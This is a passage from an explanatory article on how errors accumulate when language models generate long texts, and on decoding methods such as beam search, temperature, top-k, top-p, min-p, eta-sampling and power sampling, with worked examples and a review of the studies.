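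The chance $q$ of derailing at each step is the share of the training text made up of tokens that occur only once. If 2 words in a text of 10 occur once, $q$ is 20%. After $t$ steps, the average entropy has risen by

$$C\big(1-(1-q)^t\big)\approx C\,q\,t\quad\text{while } qt \text{ is small,}$$

so entropy climbs in a straight line at first, and the total excess over a text grows with the square of its length.

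How quickly $q$ shrinks with more training data depends on how common rare tokens are. Suppose that token frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, a classic result from statistics gives

$$q\;\propto\;m^{\,1/\alpha-1}$$

More data repeats tokens that had occurred only once, but it also adds new tokens that occur once. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, ten times as much data cuts $q$ by 54%. If $\alpha$ is 1.1, which gives the distribution a heavier tail of rare tokens, the cut is only 19%, and it approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

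A large model's training data contains plenty of examples of individual tokens. But Cao and colleagues suppose that some concepts and turns of phrase will always appear only once in the data, however much of it there is.

To test the prediction, they fitted a power law to each family's calibration error, the average gap between entropy and log loss. An exponent of 0 means that size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means faster improvement:

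| Text | $\alpha$ | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times larger has a 26% smaller error. Halving the error requires a model about 200 times larger, compared with about seven times larger when the exponent is −0.35.

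The measured exponents fit the prediction loosely. Code improves faster than prose in both groups, as predicted, but there are only three kinds of text, and two of them behave alike. The predicted value for Wikipedia isn't meaningful, since the formula requires $\alpha$ to be above 1. The prediction also concerns the amount of training data, so applying it to model size assumes that the two grow together. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so by this reasoning the larger ones shouldn't improve at all, but they do improve on code. Cao and colleagues call for more datasets and for controlled training data.

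Cao and colleagues summarise their results by saying that larger models accumulate error at a similar rate to smaller ones. This describes prose from the two older model families well, but in the newer ones, an exponent of −0.13 implies that the error roughly halves across the Qwen range, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suspect that developers of newer models finish training on cleaner, less varied text, but the developers haven't published the details.

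### Lower entropy at the price of higher log loss

People get long, coherent texts out of large models partly because they seldom use plain sampling from a base model. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, entropy fell and log loss on human text rose. The temperature that balanced the two was similar for small and large models, which may explain why people truncate about as much with large models as with small ones.

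Instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, had the same two effects in the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The largest Qwen models ended up with too little entropy. But the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 appeared to be further from calibration than its base models. Cao and colleagues suspect an unresolved fault in how their software split text into tokens for the Llama 3 models.

A higher log loss means that the altered model gives less probability to what people actually write. Cao and colleagues use it as a measure of lost diversity. They prove that this loss isn't inevitable, using a method that changes the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be after it:

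$$\tilde Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;\exp\Big\{(1+a_t)\log Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})-a_t\,\hat H(x_{\le t})\Big\}$$

Here $\hat H$ is the predicted total entropy of everything that follows, and $a_t$ is a parameter fitted at each position to minimise log loss. Suppose a rare surname and a stray symbol each have a probability of 1%, but ordinary prose would follow the surname and gibberish would follow the symbol. Lowering the temperature reduces both probabilities equally, whereas the new method with a positive $a_t$ reduces the symbol's probability far more.

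If the entropy predictions are off by at most $\delta$ on average and the settings are well fitted, the remaining calibration error is about $2\delta$ per token, and the log loss is no higher than before. The method works through the positions from last to first and needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, each trained on many sampled continuations, so nobody could run it on a real model. Braverman and colleagues had already shown that sharpening the probabilities of whole texts calibrates a model without raising its log loss, but doing so requires summing over every possible text.

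### Can a model recover from a bad start?

The derailment model assumes that a text never recovers once it goes wrong. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether it can. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens taken from the article or generated by the model. The model then wrote another 20 tokens. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations of human text should have been clearly better than the continuations of the model's own text, and the gap should have grown with longer prefixes.

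The difference was tiny. Human prefixes improved automatic scores of the continuations' quality and variety by about 1% or less, and the improvement did not grow noticeably as the prefix got longer. When people rated the quality of the continuations on a scale from 0 to 5, the difference was between 0.02 and 0.04 points. The difference in how well a continuation fitted its context was about 0.12 points, but He and colleagues point out that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since it is harder to fit a context that is itself poorly written.

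They also trained a small transformer on text from a larger one, so that the true probabilities were known. The small model's next-token distributions were 1% to 3% further from the larger model's when the small model had written the prefix than when the larger model had. When they shuffled the words of the prefix, the distance went up by almost 90%. So the method can detect a damaged prefix, and the small model's own prefixes had little effect.

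The model also recovered from shuffled prefixes. The more text it wrote after the scrambled words, the closer its continuations came in quality to those written after intact text. He et al. think this ability to recover may stop errors from accumulating. They add that training also works against exposure bias, because a network usually predicts best after the openings it has seen most often, which are also the ones it writes most often.

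This last argument holds for any single rare token, which the model will hardly ever write. But a heavy-tailed distribution has so many rare tokens that a long text will probably contain some. Both sets of results may be correct for the lengths they cover. If the chance of derailing were 0.05% per token, about 3% of texts would derail within 60 tokens and 40% within 1,024. The prefixes that He and colleagues tried were at most 100 tokens long, which is still short.

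They also used a mild kind of damage, since shuffled words from an article, unlike random symbols, still reveal its subject. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, entropy climbed for a thousand tokens. If models always recovered within a few dozen tokens, it would have leveled off soon after the start. Either some derailments last, or the whole text drifts slowly in a way that short tests don't detect. Average entropy can't show which of these is happening.

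He and colleagues concede that their scores are only proxies. A model that ignored its context completely would show no exposure bias at all.

In a small measurement from 2026, the entropy of a 70-billion-parameter base model stayed about flat as the model continued its own text, whereas models of that size drifted upwards in Cao and colleagues' tests. The difference could come from shorter texts or a different kind of text, since drift varies between prose and code. Sample size may matter even more. If 5% of texts derail badly, a set of 20 texts has a 36% chance of containing none of them, in which case its average entropy would look flat. Cao and colleagues' average over 5,000 texts deserves more weight, but it comes from a single group. Running both models on the same prompts and reporting each text's entropy separately would probably settle the question.

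### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

Entropy doesn't measure whether a text is correct. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured correctness in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* using a task made up of easy steps. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It has to reply with the new total immediately, without writing out any working.

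All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The accuracy of single turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier mistake therefore didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong, so the model must have been making new mistakes more often.

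The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy. This loss was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning.

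Self-conditioning may be a result of accurate prediction. In human text, someone who has made ten mistakes in a column of sums is likely to make an eleventh. A perfect model of such text would give errors a higher probability after earlier errors, just as "Legend says" makes a wrong date more likely. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, comparing the effect to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. This would explain why better predictors still show the effect, and it means that a model could match its training text perfectly and still get worse at a long task after a few mistakes.

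Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, showed little self-conditioning. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. Another possible explanation they give is that these models work out each turn afresh, since the software deletes their earlier working and their new working doesn't refer back to earlier answers. The second explanation has some support, because deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason first. Asking those models to write out their steps or check their own answers did not remove it.

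Writing out their working also lets models do far more within one reply. When Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the sum, the large models that didn't write out their working couldn't reliably handle more than six words. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. If the steps were independent, that would be an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. Under the assumptions of LeCun's formula, raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference to the score on a short test, but it makes the task that a model has an even chance of finishing ten times as long.

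### Which part of a long task fails?

Keeping a running total requires looking up, adding and remembering, so you can't tell from a wrong answer which of these failed. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a similar task separately. The model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and no reasoning, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it had to increase a counter by one, copy a short code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval ran 20 ledgers on each of two machines.

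The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in copying and adding stayed around 0.4% per step on the first machine, although a moderate increase can't be ruled out. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. Its error rate on the first machine rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Even there, the model missed duplicates of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier no more often late in the ledger than early on. The new errors came from duplicates of codes 150 or 300 steps back, which can only occur late, and from false alarms, where the model reported a new code as already seen. False alarms rose from 1 in the first half to 39 in the second. Errors still became more frequent when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, so self-conditioning probably isn't the whole explanation. However, this comparison is based on five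 late errors per machine.

A second experiment tested the effect of a single mistake. At about step 100, Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every later step, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. Without the reminders, the mistake persisted, but the model still added one correctly each time. This failure differs from self-conditioning, in which old mistakes make new ones more likely. The instructions had told the model to keep counting, so continuing from the last number was sensible.

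The counter also went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every step, while copying and adding were hardly affected. In a repeat of this test, the counter failed within the first 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when given an exact reminder before each step, and in 19 when given neutral text of the same length instead. After a single reminder, about half of the runs returned to the right count for at least five steps, but half of those later went wrong again.

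These results come from one author, one artificial task in French and mostly one small model, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to other systems. The method of scoring each component separately matters more than the rates, because a single score for the whole task would have combined a component that never failed with one that got steadily worse.

### The same mismatch without left-to-right order

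Masked diffusion models are language models that can fill in a text's tokens out of order instead of writing from left to right. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a real text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with every token hidden and predicts them all. The sampler keeps the predictions with the highest probability, hides the rest again, and repeats until the text is complete.

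From the second round on, the network therefore predicts from its own earlier guesses, although in training every visible token was real. *MemDLM* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers that call this exposure bias, the same term used for ordinary language models. So left-to-right order can't be the only cause of the mismatch.

Pei and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch by training the network on two successive rounds of filling in, with a small set of temporary parameters that adapts to each text. Their models became better at finding facts in long documents. In one test with about 8,000 tokens of context, accuracy rose from 79% to 96%. However, the visible tokens in these rounds still come from real text, so the network never receives its own wrong predictions as input. The improvement may come more from the extra memory that the temporary parameters provide than from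 any greater tolerance of mistakes.

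## Why are the probabilities altered before a token is drawn?

Plain sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly, but people rarely use it. They also don't usually search for the most likely text.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares beam search with plain sampling on the same prompt. GPT-2 was given the opening of a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which kept 32 partial texts at a time, it began a sentence about a university study and then repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. With plain sampling, it produced a story about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge".

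### Why the likeliest text is untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $7\times10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of $0.6^{60}\times0.4^{40}$, or about $6\times10^{-30}$, which is 11 million times smaller.

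But only one sequence has 100 heads, and in practice nobody will ever see it. About $1.4\times10^{28}$ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they come up 8% of the time. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to text. People regularly choose words to which a model assigns fairly low probability, so text made up only of likely words is more predictable than almost anything people write. When Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each token, it jumped repeatedly between high and low in human text but not in text from beam search.

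The coin example doesn't explain why the most likely text keeps repeating itself, though. The most likely sequence of tosses is all heads only because heads is more likely on every toss. If the coin favoured heads on odd tosses and tails on even ones, the most likely sequence would alternate. In text, the most likely next word depends on the preceding words, and people seldom write the same sentence ten times in a row, so a good model should give such repetition a low probability.

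The loops come from a separate property of the models. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase was repeated, the probability of another repetition rose. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tested, even randomly chosen ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can't leave a loop once the repeated phrase has become the most probable continuation. Plain sampling will eventually draw something else, although that may take a while if each repeated token has a probability of 0.99.

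The most likely text can also be empty. Each additional token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1. If every token in a 200-token text has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. Stopping immediately is more likely than that, even if the end token has only a one-in-a-million chance. With the unicorn prompt, the two largest GPT-2 models stopped immediately when beam search kept 64 or more partial texts, so a more thorough search gave a worse result.

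Beam search works better for tasks like translation, where the input largely determines what to write. Holtzman and colleagues cite reports of similar problems even in these tasks when the search keeps very many partial texts.

### The weakness of plain sampling

Plain sampling too often draws tokens from the tail of the distribution, which consists of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Aboulalaâ estimates that their combined probability is typically a few percent. If it is 3%, a text of 20 tokens has a 46% chance of containing at least one, and a text of 500 tokens almost certainly does.

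An odd token can clearly do some damage to the text that follows. Like Braverman and colleagues, Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity was higher on its own plain samples than on human text. They interpret this as a sign that GPT-2 drew too many unlikely tokens, which disrupted its later predictions. Aboulalaâ's claim that one such token derails everything after it is too strong, since the model that He and colleagues tested recovered even from shuffled text.

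### Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p

Temperature, written $T$, divides every score by the same number before the softmax:

$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}\;\propto\;p(v)^{1/T}$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution and $\tilde p$ the altered one. Since $e^{z/T}$ equals $(e^{z})^{1/T}$, dividing $z$ by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If one token is ten times as likely as another, it becomes a hundred times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about three times as likely at 2. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches 0, and a uniform distribution over all tokens as $T$ grows. No temperature above 0 reduces a token's probability to zero.

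Truncation does remove tokens. It keeps a set $A$ of candidates, gives all other tokens a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}p(u)}\quad\text{if } v\in A,\qquad \tilde p(v)=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

The common methods differ only in how they choose $A$:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. This is simple, but no single $k$ suits every context. After "The capital of France is", even the tenth candidate is probably wrong, while after "The story begins with", hundreds may be fine.
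- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it so that the number of candidates would grow when the model is uncertain and shrink when it is confident.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one. It comes from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024). A strong favourite raises the threshold, and a flat distribution lowers it.

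Suppose a model has to continue "The soup was" and considers only six tokens. The table shows each token's probability, in percent, before and after each change:

| Token | Plain | $T=0.5$ | $T=2$ | Top-k, $k=3$ | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50 | 78.9 | 31.9 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 51.5 |
| cold | 20 | 12.6 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| salty | 12 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
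| thin | 9 | 2.6 | 13.5 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| gone | 6 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Tuesday | 3 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p stops at "thin" because the first four tokens add up to 91%. Min-p keeps every token with a probability of at least 5%, a tenth of that of "hot". Here min-p removes only the token that makes no sense, but that is because of the settings, since top-k with $k=5$ or top-p at 0.95 would keep the same five tokens.

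The methods differ more when the distribution changes shape. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely, top-k with $k=3$ would keep 3 of them, top-p at 0.9 would keep 900, and min-p would keep them all.

The order in which a sampler applies temperature and truncation can change which tokens it keeps. In the soup example, if it truncates first, top-p at 0.9 keeps four tokens and min-p at 0.1 keeps five, as in the table. If it first applies a temperature of 2, top-p also keeps "gone", and min-p keeps all six tokens, including "Tuesday". Top-k keeps the same tokens either way, because temperature doesn't change their ranking.

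### Truncation as undoing smoothing

Hewitt and colleagues offer an explanation of why truncation helps. It starts from the little probability that log loss pushes a model to keep on every word. They describe the model's distribution as a mixture:

$$p(v\mid x_{<t})=\lambda\,p^*(v\mid x_{<t})+(1-\lambda)\,q(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution, $q$ is a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, and $\lambda$ is close to 1 and depends on the context. Truncation is meant to recover the set of words that have nonzero probability under the true distribution.

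If the smoothing takes up 3% of the total probability, spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it adds only 0.0000006 to each token. A sampler can safely keep a token with a probability of 0.001, because most of that must come from the true distribution. But if a token's probability is 0.0000006, all of it may come from the smoothing.

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a 5-gram model, an older kind of model that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text. Its text makes sense locally without smoothing, but with smoothing it turns to nonsense as soon as the model draws a word that never followed the previous four, because the model has no counts for what comes after the new sequence. The example exaggerates the danger for current models, which are neural networks and can use what they learned from similar contexts.

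Their account also shows a flaw in top-p. When a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 of coming next. Top-p at 0.95 then removes every other word, even one with a probability of several percent. Min-p at 0.05 does the same, because its threshold of 0.048 is higher than the other words' combined probability of 0.04.

Hewitt and colleagues propose a method called eta-sampling, which keeps only words with a probability above

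$$\eta=\min\big(\epsilon,\;\sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\big)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats, and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.0009. The threshold never rises above 0.0009, so several words can follow "Donald". If the distribution is as spread out as 1,000 equally likely words, $e^{-h}$ is 0.001 and the threshold falls to 0.00003. In their tests, people found long documents written this way more plausible than those from earlier methods. They admit that one of their assumptions, that models need less smoothing in high-entropy contexts, is tenuous.

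*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a true probability above zero. This guarantee is modest, because it also allows a token that people would write once in a billion times.

They then went beyond thresholds by using a known source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A network computes tens of thousands of scores from a context vector of only a few thousand numbers, so it can't produce every possible combination of probabilities. This causes some errors to follow a pattern, which they used to prove, without relying on a threshold, that certain tokens have a true probability above zero. Their method did better than threshold truncation when the settings kept the text close to greedy decoding.

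### The text that truncation rules out

Truncation treats a rare but sensible word the same as a stray one with the same probability. If a person writes a word outside the allowed set, the truncated model could never have produced that text, so its log loss on it is infinite.

Restricting the model to an allowed set of tokens can rule out most human texts, even if people rarely choose a token outside that set. If they did so 3% of the time, independently at each position, the model could reproduce only about 5% of human texts of 100 tokens. It could often write something close to the others, but not the same words.

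Meister and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision (most of what the model writes is good) and recall (the model can write most of what people write). Training with log loss rewards recall. Users tend to care more about precision, because they notice a bad answer but not a good one that the model can no longer give. In their experiments, truncation and similar changes worsened measures of recall but, with suitable settings, improved measures of precision. Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off when lower temperatures reduced entropy but increased log loss.

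Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Min-k Sampling* that any strong truncation may also remove the right answer when it is an obscure name with a very low probability.

### Is one method better than another?

A fair comparison uses settings that make the methods' text equally varied, since almost any method can look better when its text is less varied. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (Nadeem, Cho and colleagues, 2020) compared many settings of top-k, top-p and temperature in this way, using a small GPT-2 model trained further on news text. At a given level of variety, people rated the quality of the text about the same for each method.

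They also tested a method that removes tokens at random from anywhere in the distribution, except for the most likely one. On automatic measures, it did about as well as the others. If 3% of the probability is spread over tens of thousands of junk tokens, removing 90% of them at random removes about 90% of that probability. The result suggests that reducing the tail as a whole matters more than exactly which tokens are removed.

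### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* claimed that min-p beats other methods in both quality and variety, and it was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that it doesn't support the claim.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize a study in which people scored texts for quality and diversity. The inventors of min-p wrote that their method "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings". According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the inventors left out a third of the scores, those for sampling with temperature alone, and later added them to the table without changing the conclusions. The inventors' statistical test also pooled all the settings, including one with top-p at 0.1, which puts top-p at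 a severe disadvantage.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests on the scores from the high-diversity setting, comparing min-p with each of the two other methods at three temperatures, for quality and for diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of the tests at the usual 5% level, but in only one after correction for the number of tests.

This refutes the claim that min-p is "consistently" better, but doesn't show that it is no better than the others. Each test used scores from just 53 people and the correction is strict, so a small advantage could easily have been missed. All twelve differences favoured min-p, although they are not independent because they share the same raters and min-p scores. The only advantage that remained significant after the correction was in quality, compared with temperature alone, at a temperature of 3.

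The inventors of min-p responded with a second study, using longer texts and less extreme settings for top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues report that min-p again had an advantage only at settings where its own scores were lower than at gentler ones. Someone who wanted the best text would have chosen a temperature of 1, where min-p had no advantage.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for each method's best score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, at temperatures from 0 to 3. They gave each method the same number of attempts to find good settings. Min-p did about as well as the others, and with the standard prompt format it beat them for 2 of 12 models. However, accuracy is highest at low temperatures, so the best scores will mostly be found there, and comparing them can't reveal an advantage at high temperatures.

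The critics also object to a comparison in which a language model acted as judge. They say the inventors tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. The critics based these claims on data the inventors had published.

### The effect depends on the temperature and the model

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested whether truncation helps at the temperatures people use. Default temperatures are mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, while the inventors of min-p had reported gains at 1.5 to 3.

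La Rosa tested thirteen openly available post-trained models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Each answered 50 questions from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. La Rosa ran every sampled configuration three times. For ten of the models, La Rosa also ran a full comparison of greedy decoding, temperature alone and six forms of truncation, including top-p and min-p applied both before and after temperature.

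Between 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro with temperature alone, and the other seven lost at most 10. These are the MMLU-Pro scores for a model of each kind, in percent:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 47.8 | 39.7 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| Top-k, $k=40$ | 51.2 | 43.3 | 26.8 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
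| Top-p, 0.95 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 62.9 |

For the six models that kept their accuracy and went through the full comparison, no truncation method was clearly more accurate than temperature alone at settings of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, though a true gain of up to 9 points is still possible. For the fragile models, which lost accuracy, every truncation method raised accuracy at a temperature of 1.3.

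At a temperature of 1.3, many more of the fragile models' answers ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion, but the models didn't give more wrong answers. In La Rosa's examples at this temperature, Llama-3.1-8B starts reasoning sensibly, then writes unrelated words without recovering before it reaches the limit.

The models that coped with a temperature of 1.3 still failed at higher ones. La Rosa tested one fragile and two robust models at temperatures up to 2.0. With temperature alone, the accuracy of all three fell to less than half its level at 0.7. Top-p delayed this collapse in half of the combinations of model and test, and min-p delayed it further. Top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score, prevented the collapse up to 2.0.

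It isn't clear why some models are more fragile than others. Post-training plays some part, since Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but Hermes-3 lost only half as much accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern while testing a method of their own. With Llama-3-8B, top-k, top-p and min-p all scored between 75% and 76% on GSM8K at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, top-k fell to 54%, top-p to 47% and min-p to 63%. With Qwen3-4B, all three still scored about 93% at a temperature of 2.

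Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and test. La Rosa cites Masoudian and colleagues, who ran three models in five text-generation programs and got different scores even with greedy decoding, which involves no sampling. La Rosa therefore used one program for the whole comparison, then repeated the temperature test on three models in a second program. Llama-3.2-3B lost 37 points on MMLU-Pro in the first program and 36 in the second, so the program didn't cause the collapse.

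La Rosa's study used only fifty questions per test, its MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, and it tried only one setting for each truncation method. More importantly, it didn't cover stories and other open-ended writing, which truncation was originally meant for.

Ding and colleagues tested creative writing by having a language model compare each text with one from greedy decoding. With Llama-3-8B at a temperature of 1, top-k, top-p and min-p each won about half of their comparisons. At a temperature of 3, min-p still won 52%, while top-k won 1% and top-p won none. Min-p therefore seems to keep text readable at temperatures where top-k and top-p fail. But its win rate was no higher at 3 than at 1, so the higher temperature would be worthwhile only if it made the texts more varied, which the test didn't measure.

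## Is lowering the temperature the same as preferring likelier texts?

No. A lower temperature favours the likelier tokens at each step, and this can make the likeliest text rarer. To favour likelier texts, one would have to raise the probability of every whole text to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and then rescale once, over all texts:

$$Q_\alpha(x)=\frac{Q(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}Q(x')^\alpha}$$

Here $Q$ is the model's own distribution, and researchers call $Q_\alpha$ the power distribution. Sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ raises each next-token probability to the same power but rescales at every token, which changes the resulting distribution over texts.

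### Sun and rain, sharpened two ways

These are the toy weather model's documents with $\alpha=2$, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/2:

| Document | Plain sampling | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.289 |
| sun again | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.289 |
| rain | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.416 |
| rain again | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

"Rain" starts as the most likely document. The power distribution raises its probability to 0.42, while the lower temperature cuts it to 0.30, below both "sun" documents. When the first token is sampled, temperature adjusts the probabilities of the possible first tokens, not of whole documents. It therefore raises "sun" from 0.60 to 0.69, even though that probability is split between two documents.

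In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) write the power distribution one token at a time, which isolates what temperature leaves out:

$$Q_\alpha(v\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;Q(v\mid x_{<t})^\alpha\,\zeta(v),\qquad \zeta(v)=\sum_{c}Q(c\mid x_{<t},v)^\alpha$$

The sum runs over every continuation $c$ after the token $v$. Without the factor $\zeta$, the formula is the same as the temperature formula. $\zeta$ is close to 1 if a single continuation has nearly all the probability, and close to 0 if many continuations share it. After "sun" it is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, and after "rain" it is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Multiplying these by $0.6^2$ and $0.4^2$ respectively and rescaling makes "rain" the first token 42% of the time, compared with 31% at temperature 1/2. Nothing follows the last token, so the two methods agree there.

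For $\alpha=2$, both distributions can also be sampled by drawing pairs and keeping only matches. Sampling from the power distribution amounts to drawing two documents independently and starting again unless they are identical. Sampling at temperature 1/2 amounts to drawing two candidates for each token in turn and redrawing both until they match. The second method never discards earlier tokens, so it can't penalise a first token whose continuations seldom match. The first method is impractical for long texts. If two draws matched half the time at each token, two 100-token texts would match about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

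*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that the two distributions can be almost completely different even for texts of two tokens. Suppose a text starts with "a" one time in eleven and otherwise with "b". The same token always follows "a", while any of 10,000 equally likely tokens can follow "b". About 1% of texts start with "a" at temperature 1/2, compared with about 99% under the power distribution with $\alpha=2$.

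In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) argue that this preference helps with reasoning, where a single early token can commit the text to a poor approach. With $\alpha=4$, the power distribution favors a token that has only one continuation over a token up to eight times as likely whose probability is spread evenly over 16 continuations. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a model answering "2 + 2" starts by planning with probability 0.4 or guessing with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. The model is right 71% of the time under plain sampling, 74% at a temperature of 1/4, and 86% under the power distribution with $\alpha=4$.

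The example works because planning leads to one dominant text, which happens to be correct. The power distribution favors any answer whose probability is concentrated in a single wording. Suppose a model gave the right answer 60% of the time, in ten equally likely wordings, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. Sampling from the power distribution with $\alpha=4$ would then give the wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

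### Truncation also rescales at every token

Top-k, top-p and min-p distort the probabilities of whole texts in a similar way. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) illustrates this with a model that adds two tokens to "The cat sat on". The sampler keeps the two most likely candidates at each step. The first candidates are "the" (0.3) and "a" (0.1). After "the", the top two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. After "a", they have only 0.1 each, and one of them is "fence".

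Under plain sampling, "a fence" has a probability of 1%. The four texts that survive truncation have a total probability of 0.26, so rescaling once over all four would give "a fence" 3.8%. Rescaling at each token gives it $0.25\times0.5$, or 12.5%, because the sampler removes 80% of the probability after "a" and rescaling there divides all of it between the two surviving tokens.

In general, truncation divides a text's probability by the share of probability kept at each step:

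$$\tilde Q(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n}$$

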